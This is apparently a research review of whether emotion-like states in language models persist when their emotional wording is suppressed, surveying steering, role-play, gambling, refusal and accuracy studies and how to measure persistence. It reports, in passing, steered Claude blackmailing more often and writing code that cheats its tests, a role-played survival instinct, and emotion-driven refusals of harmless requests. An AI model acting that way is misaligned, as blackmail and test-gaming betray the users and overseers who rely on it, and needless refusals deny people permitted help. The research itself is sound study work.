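Adding only a name nearly tripled the share of surface acting. The same model therefore hides feelings more or less often depending on which character it is playing, as character-driven imitation requires. The first column is also relevant because an assistant told to use flat wording usually has no fictional character to play. If it followed the same default, it would portray someone who has talked themselves out of the feeling, and its choices should return to normal. Character-driven imitation therefore predicts persistence only when the character stays upset.

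But the study probably undercounts concealment. GPT-5.4 wrote the endings under a rule that every surface-acting option must contain one involuntary sign of the real feeling, such as the shaking hands, so no option fitted a character who hides emotions perfectly. This may be why Hannibal Lecter, the murderous psychiatrist who rarely loses his composure, came out as 91% deep acting and 8% surface acting. Saim and Jiang also asked only how a character would react, and did not test whether the hidden feeling influenced a later decision.

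A crowd simulation comes closer to combining flat expression with changed behaviour. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) prompts a language model to role-play each member of a crowd. Each prompt includes the person's personality scores, and it gives their current emotion as two numbers between −1 and 1, one for how pleasant it is and one for how activated the person feels. The model then picks a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving.

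Durupinar isolated this step by keeping the surroundings harmless and setting the emotion directly. Given a panicked state (pleasantness −0.6, activation 0.7), "neurotic" agents frowned and shielded themselves in all 40 samples. "Stable" agents showed neutral faces and no gestures in all 40, which Durupinar describes as masking the internal state.

The stable agents' movement is more revealing, because it varied with their emotion while their faces did not. The emotion consisted of two numbers in a prompt that told the model to play a part. The agents kept neutral faces in every state Durupinar tried (panicked, angry, calm and elated), but they walked purposefully in every panicked or angry sample, and strolled in every calm sample and 92% of the elated ones. Durupinar counts movement as a form of expression, although it also controls how the agents walk through the simulated space.

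That strongly supports the claim that imitation can produce what the masking view predicts. It is less clear that the stable agents were hiding anything, because the model also updates the two numbers in the same reply, so a stable agent may have been calming down. Even neurotic agents kept a neutral expression when elated, which suggests that harmless surroundings encourage a neutral expression in any agent.

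These results came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and other models can behave differently. In most scenes, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini barely distinguished stable from neurotic people, and when it ran the crowd simulation, panic spread to no new agents in 20 runs. So a researcher can't predict what a model will do from the character alone. Durupinar says the findings should not be read as evidence that the agents experience emotions.

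### What psychologists expect an emotion to do

Role-play could produce emotional behaviour without the model having an emotional state of its own. Other critics question whether the representations inside Claude do enough to count as emotions, whether they belong to the model or to a character it plays. These critics include James Gross, whose suppression experiments supply much of the human evidence for masking. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, published in June 2026, Gross and Amit Goldenberg respond to the findings of Sofroniew and colleagues, arguing that emotions mainly serve to interpret situations and to reorganise how a person responds to them.

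Gross's reappraisal instruction changes the interpretation step, in which a person judges whether an event is new, whether it matters to them, whether they can control it and who caused it. Depending on these judgments, the same event may frighten one person and excite another. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something similar, since it evaluates a conversation and forms representations that follow the conversation's emotional significance. They call this "partial support" in their abstract but describe the evidence as mixed in the body of the paper.

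Goldenberg and Gross are concerned that Claude's emotion vectors are too uniform. A review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent, specific set of brain regions for each emotion, and later work suggests that the brain's response varies between people and occasions. To Goldenberg and Gross, a fear vector that is the same every time looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means than like a process of becoming afraid. *Functional Emotion Without Character* similarly concludes that the best current evidence is about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

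This objection depends heavily on how Sofroniew and colleagues built the vectors, since averaging over many stories yields a single direction however much the stories differ. Having a single direction therefore can't show that fear in Claude is always the same, or that Claude lacks the variety found in people. The vectors still respond to suitable passages in text unlike the original stories, so the stories must have something in common, but how much else varies from case to case is an open question.

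Goldenberg and Gross put more weight on how an emotion reorganises the person who has it. When people become afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster and remember frightening details better, and their bodies prepare to act. Anger makes them readier to confront someone, and guilt makes them want to repair the damage. These changes last longer than a reflex and fade as the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross treat them as part of the emotion itself and find nothing like them in Claude. They argue that the network has the same structure each time it runs, and that an emotion representation influences the output just as any other feature of the context would.

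For a language model, they would want to see changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of its responses. The changes would have to last and affect several processes together, so a shift in the probability of the next token would not be enough. They do not require a face, a pulse or conscious feeling. As a comparison, they describe a group under threat. The fear has no single body, but the members together pay closer attention to the danger and decide more quickly.

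Sofroniew and colleagues did not run such a test, so Goldenberg and Gross have better support for calling the evidence incomplete than for stating that Claude has no such changes. Although a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed structure, it recalculates for each text how strongly every token draws on the earlier ones. This calculation, called attention, could in principle narrow. The amount a model reasons before it answers is a rough equivalent of speed. In the invented trial, a researcher could check whether the three failures make the model draw more on the words about winning nothing and reason more briefly before it chooses, and whether both changes carry over to an unrelated task. Even a positive result would not rule out character-driven imitation, because a convincing portrayal of a frightened person would also be hasty and preoccupied with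 the danger.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the "desperate" and "calm" vectors separately, and increasing "desperate" alone raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. Goldenberg and Gross's critique mistakenly attributes this rise to increasing "desperate" while suppressing "calm". A single representation therefore has a larger effect than the critique implies, although it is still an effect on output.

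The masking view can still hold despite this critique, because an affect-like state could change a model's choices even when the model is told to avoid emotional wording, whether or not a psychologist would call that state fear.

### The reply to "just" character simulation

Sofroniew and colleagues argue against dismissing their vectors as "just" character simulation. Claude does its tasks by playing the Assistant character, they reply, so whatever represents that character's emotions also helps determine what Claude does. When they made the character more desperate, Claude wrote code that cheated on its tests. A user who relied on that code would have the same problem whether the desperation was Claude's own or performed.

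Most of the role-play account can be conceded. Sofroniew and colleagues say that it shaped their interpretation, and they compare the model to an author writing about the Assistant as a character in a novel. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour "modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", so imitation is part of the definition. They also found no clear sign that Claude has emotion representations it uses only for itself. When they replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" in their dialogues with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got nearly the same vectors.

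The role-play account describes base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Shanahan and colleagues consider it unclear how well the account holds after that training, and say the line between the model and its characters may begin to blur. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the activity of Claude's emotion vectors before and after the training, and found a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. Much of the pattern therefore comes from learning to predict human text, as the imitation view implies, but the later training changes it more on emotionally charged prompts, which are the ones that matter here.

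The reply to this view is that the emotions can matter even if the model is only imitating them. Shanahan and colleagues agree. They warn that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. They add that someone who has sent money to a fraudster's account will take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

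Sofroniew and colleagues also question whether an emotion in a language model has to be sustained, as Goldenberg and Gross later required. Claude can look back at earlier text, so it could behave consistently without keeping an emotion active in between. Whether Claude has any lasting state is a separate question. But if a representation of desperation changes Claude's choices while its wording stays flat, word-driven imitation is wrong about that case. In that case, the masking view and character-driven imitation differ only on whose desperation it is. The vectors alone aren't enough to determine that, because Claude uses nearly the same ones for whoever is speaking.

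## How persistence is measured and what can imitate it

A researcher can measure persistence with the four conditions of the invented trial to test whether a model's own emotional words influence its choices. The measurement needs several checks, because leftover emotion in the wording, extra text in the prompt or a side effect of the instruction can look like persistence.

### Four conditions and a ratio

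The four conditions combine a neutral or emotional induction with free or flat wording, and all use the same gambles. Suppose an induction meant to provoke anger makes a model gamble more. These invented figures give the share of risky choices in each condition.

| | Neutral induction | Emotional induction | Effect of the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free wording | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| Flat wording | 36% | 50% | 14 points |

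The effect under each wording is the emotional share minus the neutral share. Persistence is the flat effect divided by the free one:

R = E_flat / E_free = (50 − 36) / (58 − 40) = 14 / 18 ≈ 0.78.

A ratio of 1 means the instruction left the effect intact, and a ratio of 0 means the effect disappeared. The ratio exceeds 1 if the emotion has a larger effect under flat wording, and it is negative if the effect changes direction.

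The neutral induction with flat wording is the easiest condition to leave out. In this example, the flat-wording instruction alone lowers risky choices from 40% to 36%. A researcher who skipped that condition would compare 50% with 40%, find an effect of only 10 points, and put persistence at 0.56.

Changing a model's tone, by training or by instruction, can have side effects of this kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, mainly studied models trained to write more warmly. As a control, they trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives detailed results for two of these three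 models. On questions with no emotional content, cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy from 78.25% to 85.39% and lowered Qwen-32B's from 82.59% to 81.38%. Telling the original models to be warm raised accuracy on the same questions by 4.4 points in Llama-70B and lowered it by 4.1 points in Qwen-32B.

Asking a model for one style trait can unintentionally change others. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared replies to prompts with and without a style request such as "Please be concise in your response". A judge model found the concise reply more expert than the ordinary one in only 25.6% of comparisons. A request for neutral language could similarly change more than the tone, although the study measured how replies came across, not what models chose.

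### When the ratio misleads

The cold-training results come close to the four conditions because some questions followed a message in which the user expressed sadness. But the sadness was the user's, and the flat style came from training. Llama-70B's accuracy was as follows.

| | Plain question | Question from a sad user | Effect of sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.25% | 78.51% | +0.26 points |
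| Cold-trained model | 85.39% | 82.86% | −2.53 points |

Dividing the second effect by the first gives a persistence of about −10, which is meaningless because sadness barely affected the original model. The ratio is only worth computing when the effect under free wording is clearly different from zero.

Averaging over models can create the same problem. In the card game that Ho and colleagues used, their simplest agent tried fewer decks early on when anger was induced in two Qwen models (effect sizes −0.85 and −0.87), and more when it was induced in GPT-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B (0.33 and 0.56). The average of the four is about −0.2, so a ratio computed from pooled data would divide by a small number that describes none of the models. Persistence should be computed separately for each model.

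A model that almost always or almost never gambles is also hard to study. Tak and colleagues found that prompts inducing fear sometimes made Qwen3-8B stop gambling almost entirely, which left too little variation to fit a risk curve. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, five of the nine chat models gambled in 94% to 99.9% of trials in which the gamble was worth more on average than the sure sum. Many models would therefore choose an even chance of winning 110 pounds over a sure 50 almost every time, whatever had happened before. When the two options were worth the same on average, most models gambled in 11% to 38% of trials, which leaves more room for an emotion to change their choices. The study therefore drew half of the sure sums in its gain-only and loss-only trials from values within 20% of the gamble's average worth. It also varied whether the gamble was option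 A or B, in case a model preferred one letter.

Near these extremes, persistence can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or log odds. Suppose the flat-wording instruction made the model so cautious that it gambled in 4% of neutral runs and 8% of emotional ones. The effect would be 4 points, for a persistence of 0.22. But the emotion would still multiply the odds of gambling by about 2.1, as it does with free wording, so all of the effect would persist in log odds. In the main example, the two scales agree closely (0.78 in points and 0.79 in log odds).

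### Why 400 trials are not enough

Suppose each of the four percentages comes from 400 independent trials. The effect shrinks by 4 points under flat wording, and the standard error of that difference combines the random variation in all four conditions:

SE = √[(0.40×0.60 + 0.58×0.42 + 0.36×0.64 + 0.50×0.50) / 400] ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about −6 to 14 points. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio, gives about 0.37 to 1.44 for persistence. The results are compatible with full persistence, but also with the instruction removing more than half of the effect.

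The effect under flat wording is much clearer. It is 14 points with an interval of about 7 to 21, so 400 trials per condition can show that some of the effect persists without showing how much. Detecting a loss of 4 points with 80% power, meaning that the experiment would find a real loss of that size four times out of five, takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.964 / 0.04² ≈ 4,700

trials per condition, or nearly 19,000 in total. The number 0.964 is the sum of the four products in the previous formula. A simple comparison of two percentages would need about half as many trials per condition.

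These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If a researcher offers 20 gambles 20 times each, the 400 results are partly repeats. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model evaluations, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation procedures are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the 4.9 points here, the true figure would be about 8 to 12 points.

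Running one gamble 400 times gives almost no evidence about how the model treats other gambles, however small the standard error. Researchers therefore usually estimate uncertainty by resampling whole gambles, each with all its repeats. Using the same gambles in every condition also helps, because differences in how attractive they are then largely cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the general case for such paired comparisons.

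*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, where a difference is known to exist. A researcher measuring persistence can do the same by running one condition twice and including a change that reliably alters the model's gambling. If the two identical runs differ, or the known change has no effect, the measurement is faulty.

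### Showing that an effect has gone or has not changed

The loss of 4 points is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the instruction had no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles, almost all of which based that claim on a non-significant result.

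An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that an effect is large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, which sets an upper and a lower bound. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true effect is at or above the upper bound and one against the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower bound. If both are significant, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies between the bounds. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them.

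Lakens illustrates this with a failed replication of an experiment in which people who saw organic food judged others' morals more harshly. The replication had 184 participants, and its two groups averaged 5.22 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.384 points or more, a bound based on what the original study could have detected.

In the worked example, the researcher might decide that a loss of less than 5 points would not matter. The 90% interval runs from about −4 to 12 points, so the loss is neither significantly different from zero nor demonstrably below 5 points. Lakens calls this outcome "undetermined". Even if the instruction had no influence on the effect, showing that the loss is below 5 points with 80% power would take about 3,300 trials per condition.

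To claim full persistence, a researcher has to show that the loss is close to zero, and to claim that the effect has disappeared, that the flat effect itself is close to zero. In both cases, the researcher needs to set the bounds for "close to zero" before seeing the results, or the bounds can be adjusted to fit them. When theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can reliably detect. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, an extension that can also show that an effect lies outside the bounds, without any loss of power.

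### Matching the texts

An emotional induction usually adds words, and the extra length may itself affect choices. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of emotion and length in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, which tested whether a user's distress makes models more supportive of rash plans, such as quitting a job to write full time. Users gave all the facts in one message, spread them over several neutral messages, or spread them over the same number of messages with expressions of burnout and desperation added. A judge model scored how strongly each reply endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100.

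| Version | Average endorsement |
|---|---|
| One message, no emotion | 12.2 |
| Several messages, no emotion | 18.6 |
| Several messages, with distress | 31.5 |

A third of the 19.3-point increase from the first version to the last, 6.4 points, appeared when the conversation became longer without becoming emotional, so comparing only those two versions would have overstated the effect of distress. Shin and colleagues conclude that length does not explain their result, which is reasonable for the remaining 12.9 points. They also treat the effect of length as absent because it was not significant (p = 0.083), which is less justified, although they acknowledge that length may play a secondary role. The distressed messages also contained extra sentences, so a stricter control would add neutral sentences of the same length.

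Many experiments lack even this much matching. In the card game, the neutral models received no scene to match the emotional scenes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, compared questions preceded by an emotional sentence with questions that had no added sentence. Adding a fearful sentence before maths problems barely changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 (95.07%, compared with 94.97% without it), but paraphrasing the problems as well lowered it to 92.80%. A researcher who rewrote the whole prompt to make it emotional, rather than only adding a sentence, could therefore easily mistake the effect of rewording for an effect of emotion.

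Matching facts is harder when the induction consists of events, because three failed programs also give the model information about its own work. A partial solution is to add a condition in which the same three programs fail because the test server has crashed. Those failures reveal little about the quality of the model's work, so a shift that remains is harder to explain as a sensible response to poor performance.

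*Whether, Not Which* (2026) points out that when test texts contain emotion words, researchers cannot tell whether a model is responding to the situation or only to the words. The clearest test of whether wording is imitating persistence therefore describes events without emotional language and doesn't present an emotional scene as the model's own statement.

### Varying the instruction

A result from a single flat-wording instruction may depend on how that instruction is phrased. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash performed worst with neutral prompts. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model was most accurate with neutral prompts when it was also told to reason step by step. Both studies concern the tone of the prompt, but their disagreement shows how much can depend on the surrounding instructions. The second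 study also suggests that tone may influence how cautious a model is, which would directly affect a measure of risk taking.

The researcher should use several phrasings of the flat-wording instruction and report persistence for each, as well as the average. Trials that share a phrasing, like trials that share a gamble, are not fully independent. Five phrasings with 80 trials each provide only five examples of the instruction, so the uncertainty estimate has to account for differences among phrasings. The researcher should also separate instructions to hide a feeling from instructions to look at the situation calmly, since the latter may change the state itself.

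The researcher should also test the flat-wording instruction both before and after the induction. Zhao and colleagues found that moving an emotional sentence from the start of a maths problem to the middle or end made little difference, but the position of a flat-wording instruction may matter, since an early one can affect how the model represents the events. The researcher can have the model reply only in code during the induction, so that unhappy replies don't build up before a late instruction and both orders produce the same kind of text.

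### Testing for leakage

Leakage need not involve emotion words, so a good test asks a judge, either a person or another model, to guess which induction came before each flat answer. If the judge does no better than chance, there is little sign of leakage. With 800 answers, half from each induction, random guessing would usually score between 46.5% and 53.5%.

The judge should not see the model's choice. In the worked example with flat wording, the model takes the gamble in 50% of emotional runs and 36% of neutral ones. A judge who guessed "emotional" whenever the model gambled and "neutral" otherwise would be right 57% of the time, even if the answers contained no emotional wording. The researcher can prevent this by removing the choice from the answers or by comparing only answers that made the same choice.

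A judge who performs at chance may also just be a poor judge, so the test should include freely worded answers, where guessing ought to be easy. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, a "calm" instruction barely changed the emotions that a second model detected in the replies. If free and flat wording are that similar, a ratio close to 1 shows very little.

Judges can be biased. The judge that Shin and colleagues used was also one of the six models they tested, so they had a model from another company score the same replies. The two models' rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.89), and a ranking by two people agreed somewhat less with the first judge's (0.70). Shin and colleagues also found that technical limits had cut some replies short, which at first made two leading models look unaffected by distress. A truncated answer can look flat, so researchers have to check that answers are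 complete before counting them as evidence of a neutral style.

If some answers do reveal the emotion, discarding them is risky because the remaining runs may be those in which the induction had the least effect. The researcher can instead replace everything the model wrote before the choice with text from a neutral run. A shift that remains after this replacement cannot come from the model's own emotional words.

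Earlier choices can also carry an emotion's effect forward. If a model gambled several times while angry and can still see those choices, it may continue the pattern after the anger has gone, even though the history contains no emotional language. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* kept earlier choices out of the history in its stock-trading task for a similar reason. Starting a new conversation for each trial avoids the problem.

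### Emotional reasoning behind a flat answer

The leakage judge needs to read the model's reasoning as well as its answer, because a neutral answer can follow anxious reasoning. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* could store reasoning only where the service that ran the models returned it. When the reasoning is unavailable, the researcher can ask for a single letter with reasoning switched off, if the model allows this. If a shift appears in that letter, it doesn't depend on the model writing emotional words. If the shift appears only when the model reasons first, the cause could be emotional words or the extra time to work out what the situation implies. Giving the model neutral reasoning copied from another run can help separate these two causes.

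### Someone else's emotion

A model may also respond to emotional material without being in any emotional state. To test this, researchers can keep the events the same and change whom they affect. In one version, the model's own programs fail and it faces replacement. In the other, the model only reads about this happening to a different assistant before choosing. If both versions shift the model's choices equally, there is little reason to attribute the shift to an emotional state in the model.

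Most experiments with emotional users lack this comparison. When distressed users asked Claude Opus 4.8 about rash plans, its endorsement fell from 10.1 to 6.9, which was not a significant change, and Shin and colleagues observed that it treated signs of vulnerability as a reason for more caution. This caution could be good advice for a vulnerable person rather than a sign that the model was upset. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, by contrast, models rated how outcomes would feel to themselves, and the study leaves open whether they would rate a user's feelings differently.

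A larger shift when the events affect the model itself would fit the masking view, but it would not rule out the model imitating a character, because an assistant in a story would also be more shaken by its own replacement than by another assistant's.

### What each view predicts

The views predict different results for some of these tests and the same result for others. The last row concerns an intervention on the model's activations. Deleting the induction from the context is a separate check of whether a state can outlast the text that produced it.

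| Test | Masking view | Word-driven imitation | Character-driven imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answers and flat reasoning, no leakage | Shift persists | Shift disappears | Shift persists if the character stays upset |
| Flat answers after emotional reasoning | Shift persists | Shift persists | Shift persists |
| Neutral text replaces the model's own earlier text | Shift persists | Shift disappears | Shift persists, perhaps more weakly |
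| The same events affect another assistant | Smaller shift | Depends on how emotionally the model writes | Smaller shift |
| "Hide your feelings" compared with "use a professional style" | Similar persistence | No persistence with either | More persistence with "hide your feelings" |
| Subtracting the emotion vector during flat answers | Choices return to normal | No shift left to remove | Choices return to normal |

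If the 14-point effect in the worked example survived all the checks for leakage and emotional reasoning, word-driven imitation could not fully explain it. The masking view and character-driven imitation would both remain possible, and the ratio of 0.78 would not favour either.

An effect on the model's choices that disappears under flat wording is harder to interpret than one that persists. When the wording is fully flat, the earlier equation, s(a + wb), reduces to s × a, the strength of the emotion representation times its direct effect on the choice. This product is zero if there is no direct effect, as the word-driven imitation account holds, but also if the instruction has reduced s to zero. Under character-driven imitation, the effect could also disappear because the model switches to portraying someone calm.

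Measuring the emotion vector can narrow down the explanation. If the vector is as active as it was with free wording but the choices have returned to normal, its direct effect on the choices must be small, which supports word-driven imitation. If the vector has weakened, the instruction may have reduced the state itself, or the vector may only reflect the flat text the model was about to write.

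## Does induced emotion shift choices, risk taking, refusals and accuracy in the first place?

To test whether an induced emotion persists when a model's emotional wording is suppressed, researchers need an outcome that the emotion reliably changes when the model can choose its words freely. Fear has changed gambling choices and hazard judgements by tens of percentage points, but emotional wording has barely changed accuracy on school maths problems. The results also depend on how researchers induced the emotion, and in some studies the emotion was the user's rather than the model's.

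### Early work on anxiety

In 2023, Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues reported that anxiety-inducing prompts made language models explore more and show more bias. One of the tasks, according to Ho and colleagues, who review this work, was a two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Exploring means trying the machine that has paid less so far. In 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave models standard anxiety questionnaires and found that the scores rose or fell depending on the text the models had just been given.

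A questionnaire score comes from what the model writes about itself, so a higher score is closer to emotional wording than to the behaviour the bandit measures. An instruction to write flatly might remove the increase without affecting any choice.

What a model writes about feelings can also differ from what it chooses. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* compared models' ratings of how wins and losses would feel with their choices between gambles, without inducing any emotion. When Gemini 3 Flash rated one outcome at a time, it gave wins of £6 to £12 about +50, the top of the scale, and losses of the same size only about −26. If its choices followed these ratings, it would accept an even chance of winning £6 or losing £12. But it was one of five models that took at most 10% of the gambles that were worth less on average than the guaranteed sum. Across models, the ratings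 did not reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did. Showing that an induction changed a model's stated feelings therefore does not show that it changed the model's behaviour.

### Choices in a card game

Ho and colleagues tested behaviour directly with the Iowa Gambling Task, using the emotional scenes described earlier, four small open models and three agent designs. The Query agent receives a list of past draws, the ReAct agent also writes brief reasoning before each draw, and the Reflexion agent keeps a short memory of lessons learned. Each setting had 18 runs, and the angry and neutral runs used the same payoffs and deck orders.

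The table shows how much anger changed the score over the first 40 draws. The score is the number of good draws minus the number of bad ones, so it can range from −40 to 40.

| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.00 | +1.67 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.78 | −3.44 | −0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.56 | +0.11 | −1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.33 | −4.00 | −4.78 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also compared profits and the scores for each block of 20 draws, for a total of 48 comparisons. Two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 2.4. However, nine of the twelve differences in the table are negative, including all three for Llama. Anger may make these models play slightly worse, but 18 runs are too few to establish such a small effect.

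The clearest effects were on how early a player settled on one deck. With the Query agent, anger made Qwen2.5-7B choose the same deck three times in a row about 11 draws earlier (effect size −1.29, p = 0.0003), but made GPT-oss-20b do so later (effect size 0.85). Coda-Forno and colleagues induced anxiety, not anger, so this does not contradict their finding, but it does show that an effect on exploration in one model may be reversed in another.

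Anger also changed how GPT-oss-20b responded to a bad start when it played as the Reflexion agent. In neutral runs, players that drew mostly from bad decks in the first 20 draws tended to switch to good ones in the next 20. Angry players were more likely to keep drawing from the same kind of deck. This pattern was significant only for GPT-oss-20b. Mood had a more general effect on people in a 2008 study by Marieke de Vries and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues set out to reproduce. Happy players improved sharply early in the game, and sad players improved more gradually.

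The results may be weak because the induction was weak. Ho and colleagues checked that their scenes conveyed the intended emotion. Models identified it in 96% of the scenes, and three people identified it in 73, 76 and 79 of 80. But the researchers told the models to judge the emotion expressed in the text, "not your own emotion", so the check doesn't show whether anything like anger was still active in the model when it drew its cards.

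### Risk taking under fear and anger

Tak and colleagues found much larger shifts in single gambles. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, normally switched from the sure sum to the gamble as soon as the gamble was worth more on average. When a prompt told it to pretend to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the stakes. When the prompt asked for anger, it gambled more often, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure sum.

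Although this effect is large, it has drawbacks for measuring persistence. A model that never gambles leaves little variation to study, and the prompt openly asks for a performance. In one example, Qwen3-8B, the larger model, was offered a choice between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. With no emotion prompt, it answered that it was indifferent. When told to act afraid, it reasoned that a scared person would want the security of immediate money, and took the $100. Adding an instruction to use flat wording would give the model conflicting requests, to act afraid and to show no emotion. If it still took the $100, it might just have applied the first request to its choices and the second to its tone.

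Steering avoids this conflict. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards fear, it gambled less, but its choices still depended on the stakes. In gambles that could lose money, the steered model accepted even a small possible loss only if it was offered an extra potential gain. The model told to act afraid rejected every such gamble.

Steering a model towards an emotion and prompting it to have that emotion can even produce opposite effects. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a choice between a gamble with known 50% odds and one with unknown odds. Sad people are less inclined than others to avoid the unknown odds. Steering towards sadness also made the model avoid them less, while telling it to be sad made it avoid them slightly more. A result about persistence under one kind of induction may therefore not apply to another.

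In a sample of its reasoning, a Qwen3-8B model steered toward fear wrote that it was shaking, then could not work out whether it was supposed to pick the better option or the worse one. A choice that follows such reasoning may have changed because the model was confused rather than more cautious. Tak and colleagues also found that both kinds of induction made Qwen3's preferences somewhat less consistent. For example, the model became more likely to prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

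They add that, for many tasks, emotional steering is largely cosmetic unless the model reasons before it answers. Turning reasoning off to keep emotional words out could therefore remove the shift even if suppressing the words has no effect, so the researcher would also have to measure the shift with reasoning off and wording unrestricted.

### Refusals when the user is distressed

Emotion can also make models refuse harmless requests. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 512 requests from four safety benchmarks, half harmless and half harmful. They made a calm and a distressed version of each by putting a first-person statement before the unchanged request. A calm statement might be "My stomach feels at ease while I describe this", while the distressed version describes the stomach as "knotted with anxiety". This is a better control than most studies have, because both versions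 contain an added sentence of similar form.

In one pair, a calm user and a distressed user both asked how to write a compelling fictional story that resembles a deception. Llama 3.1 8B gave the calm user advice on plot and misdirection, but refused to help the distressed user and suggested a mental health professional.

Miao and colleagues report that user distress raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.19% to 21.35% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% in Qwen3-8B. The rates for distressed users average three sets of requests of unequal size. Weighting all 128 requests equally lowers these rates to 19.5% and 21.1%. If the rates for calm users already use equal weights, distress caused only three more refusals in Llama but 19 more in Qwen.

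The size of Qwen's shift also depends on what counts as a refusal. Its 21.1% refusal rate implies 27 refusals across 128 distressed requests, but when Miao and colleagues sorted the replies by whether they gave a real answer, they found only 18 that did not. Llama had 25 refusals but 30 replies without a real answer, because some replies offered sympathy and never addressed the request.

The model's first word gives a more sensitive measure. Miao and colleagues compared the total probability of words that typically begin a refusal with that of words that typically begin an answer:

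M = log(Σ exp g_refuse) − log(Σ exp g_comply),

where g is the score the model gives each possible first token. Distress raised M by 0.73 in Llama and by 3.23 in Qwen. These are differences in log odds, so distress roughly doubled the odds of a refusing first word in Llama and multiplied them by about 25 in Qwen. A researcher studying persistence could use such a measure to detect shifts too small to change the final reply.

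In both models, distress also moved activations in a direction associated with refusal. Miao and colleagues captured part of this movement in 32 refusal-related features. Subtracting that part at its natural size reduced refusals only a little, but subtracting 20 times as much in Llama and 10 times as much in Qwen lowered both refusal rates to 7.29%. Miao and colleagues caution that these stronger interventions do not measure how much of the original effect the features mediated.

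### The user's emotion and the model's

In these experiments, the user is the one in distress. By analogy, suppose a customer asks a pharmacist for a large quantity of painkillers in a shaking voice. The pharmacist might refuse out of concern for the customer while feeling calm. Telling the pharmacist to speak in a neutral tone would not remove that concern, and a polite refusal would not be evidence of hidden fear.

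A shift caused by the user's distress could persist completely under flat wording even if the model had no affect-like state. The user's message stays in the context window, and what it reveals about the user may be relevant to the request. An instruction to use flat wording controls how the model replies but gives it no reason to ignore that information. Full persistence would therefore be very little evidence for or against the masking view.

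A user's emotion could still produce a related state in the model, much as one person's panic can alarm another. Researchers would have to measure that state separately and not assume that it matches the user's emotion. Claude's response to the cheerful user with chest pains showed that the two can differ. The movement towards refusal that Miao and colleagues found is not evidence of such a state, because a model could represent a reason to refuse without representing any fear of its own.

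A researcher could adapt this experiment by keeping the user calm and inducing the emotion in the model instead, through repeated failures or steering, then sending the same harmless requests. If the model refused more of them, concern for the user could not be the reason.

### Accuracy hardly changes

Zhao and colleagues also studied the user's emotion by placing a short emotional sentence before questions from six benchmarks on maths, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and a mixture of hard reasoning tasks. The sentences expressed feelings about the question or about the assistant answering it, such as "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" The main experiments used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, with random sampling switched off.

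Accuracy stayed close to its usual level in most combinations of model and task. Zhao and colleagues give exact figures for four models and six emotions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The largest fall was 1.8 percentage points, when an angry sentence lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 94.67% to 92.87%. In the other three models, no emotion changed accuracy by more than half a point. A happy sentence raised accuracy in all four models by at most 0.23 points.

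These null results held in two further tests. Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little difference on medical questions. On a set of 219 medical questions, sentences written by people had much the same effect as sentences written by GPT-4o. Accuracy varied more on questions about social situations, where a user's feelings might bear on the answer, but no emotion consistently raised or lowered it.

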